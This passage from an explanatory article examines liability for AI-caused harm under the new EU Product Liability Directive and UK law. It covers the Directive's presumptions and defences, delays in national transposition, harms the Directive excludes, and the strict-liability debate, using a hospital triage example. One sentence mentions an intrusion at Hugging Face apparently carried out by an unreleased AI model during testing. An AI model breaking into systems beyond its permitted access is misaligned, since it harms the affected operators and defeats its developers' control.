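| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
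| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

A failure of oversight design could count as evidence of a defect under the presumption about safety rules. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a patient might show that a triage system gave nurses no effective way to correct it. The preamble also mentions products that lack a legally required means of recording their operation, so a missing log could help the patient rather than defeat the claim.

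The presumption about complexity deals directly with opacity. The preamble gives the example of a claim that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and states that the claimant needn't explain why those workings make proof difficult. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. The Directive doesn't attach a percentage to "likely", so a person with a 40% chance of being right may be no better off than Gregg was.

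Manufacturers can try to disprove any of these presumptions, and they have other defences. They aren't liable if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. Nor are they liable if the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product, unless it came from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. They also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. AI developers will probably rely on this last defence often, and courts will have to decide whether it applies when nobody could have found the particular fault but everyone knew that such systems make mistakes.

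### When the Directive applies

The new rules cover products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but if an update or continued learning substantially changes an AI system after that date, the system counts as a new product according to the preamble.

Each EU country must pass its own law to implement the Directive, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria's government had published a draft but not sent a bill to parliament, and that Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November.

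These delays matter because a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another. Until a country passes a law to implement it, judges there can only interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible. Bulgaria's draft law would avoid a gap by applying retroactively.

National laws may also differ. Finland will not let manufacturers use the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, which the Directive permits. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that is less demanding than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption about complexity. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether such wording is allowed, since countries generally can't make the rules stricter or more lenient.

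### Harms that the Directive doesn't cover

Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use only for work, and damage to data they don't use for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. The Directive wouldn't have helped Sebastian Heyneman with his unwanted sponsorship in Davos, or someone refused a loan by a biased system.

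It also covers only manufacturers and others who supply products, not organisations that merely use them. A patient who blames the hospital for supervising the software badly still has to prove carelessness under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. In some cases, it would have required courts to presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI's output, and allowed them to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

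*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for reviving plans for an AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and said the law should also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly lets regulators order changes and impose fines, and it doesn't compensate injured patients.

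The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap for harm caused during testing. It exempts a manufacturer that has neither sold a product nor put it into service, so it probably would not cover an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said in an interview with Jahangir (2026), published in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament were worried about harm from companies' experiments.

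The gap is wider in Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable without fault, but it doesn't cover software supplied on its own. If the triage program came built into a bedside monitor, a patient could claim the monitor was defective, but if the hospital used the same program over the internet, the patient would have to prove negligence or rely on the hospital's own duties. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing whether to change this. Northern Ireland, unlike the rest of the UK, has to implement the EU Directive by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

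### Should developers pay even if they were careful?

The best argument for strict liability is that developers know more about their systems than anyone who might sue them. Suppose a developer could spend £2 million on a safety measure that would prevent £6 million of harm, but nobody outside the company knows about it. Under negligence law, no claimant will accuse the developer of omitting the measure, so the developer saves £2 million by doing nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for all the harm, so it would save £4 million by adopting the measure. It would also have a reason to look for new measures or to delay release.

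Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants courts to describe harms broadly, similarly argues for treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which American law already imposes strict liability. The Directive's preamble also describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share fairly the risks of modern technology, which otherwise fall on whoever happens to get hurt.

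The main argument against strict liability is that it can discourage useful systems. Suppose doctors at a group of hospitals make 800 diagnostic errors a year, of which 100 are careless, and each error costs a patient £100,000. Under negligence law, the hospitals pay £10 million. An AI that made only 400 errors would be safer, but if its developer were liable for every one, it would owe £40 million. The developer would raise its price to cover this, and the hospitals might keep relying on their doctors. Strict liability for AI alone therefore favours human decisions, even when they are more dangerous. However, it would compensate all 400 patients injured by the AI, while negligence law leaves 700 of the patients injured by doctors with nothing.

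Some losses may also be too large to insure. Insurers can predict claims fairly well when accidents are independent, but one fault in a widely used model could injure patients in hundreds of hospitals in the same week. If the damages exceeded the developer's assets, it would go bankrupt and many victims would get nothing. Weil proposes requiring insurance and awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters. Developers would then pay towards the risk of a catastrophe before it happened. English courts rarely award punitive damages, so this would need legislation in Britain.

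The EU Directive is less strict than either side of this debate might suggest, because a manufacturer is liable only for defects. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. To decide this, a court may ask what a reasonable manufacturer could have achieved, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. English judges have disagreed about this under the Consumer Protection Act. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective because the public expected clean blood, even though nobody could have detected the infection at first. In *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016), another judge found that an artificial hip that had broken was not defective, and thought a court could consider whether a product's benefits outweighed its risks.

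An injured patient's claim over a triage system could succeed or fail depending on which test the court applies. If the system assigns the wrong priority to 2% of patients and nurses working alone do so for 4%, a court that weighs benefits against risks might find no defect. A court that asks only what the public expects might find the system defective for overlooking vomiting after a blow to the head, because people expect a hospital's software to catch that.
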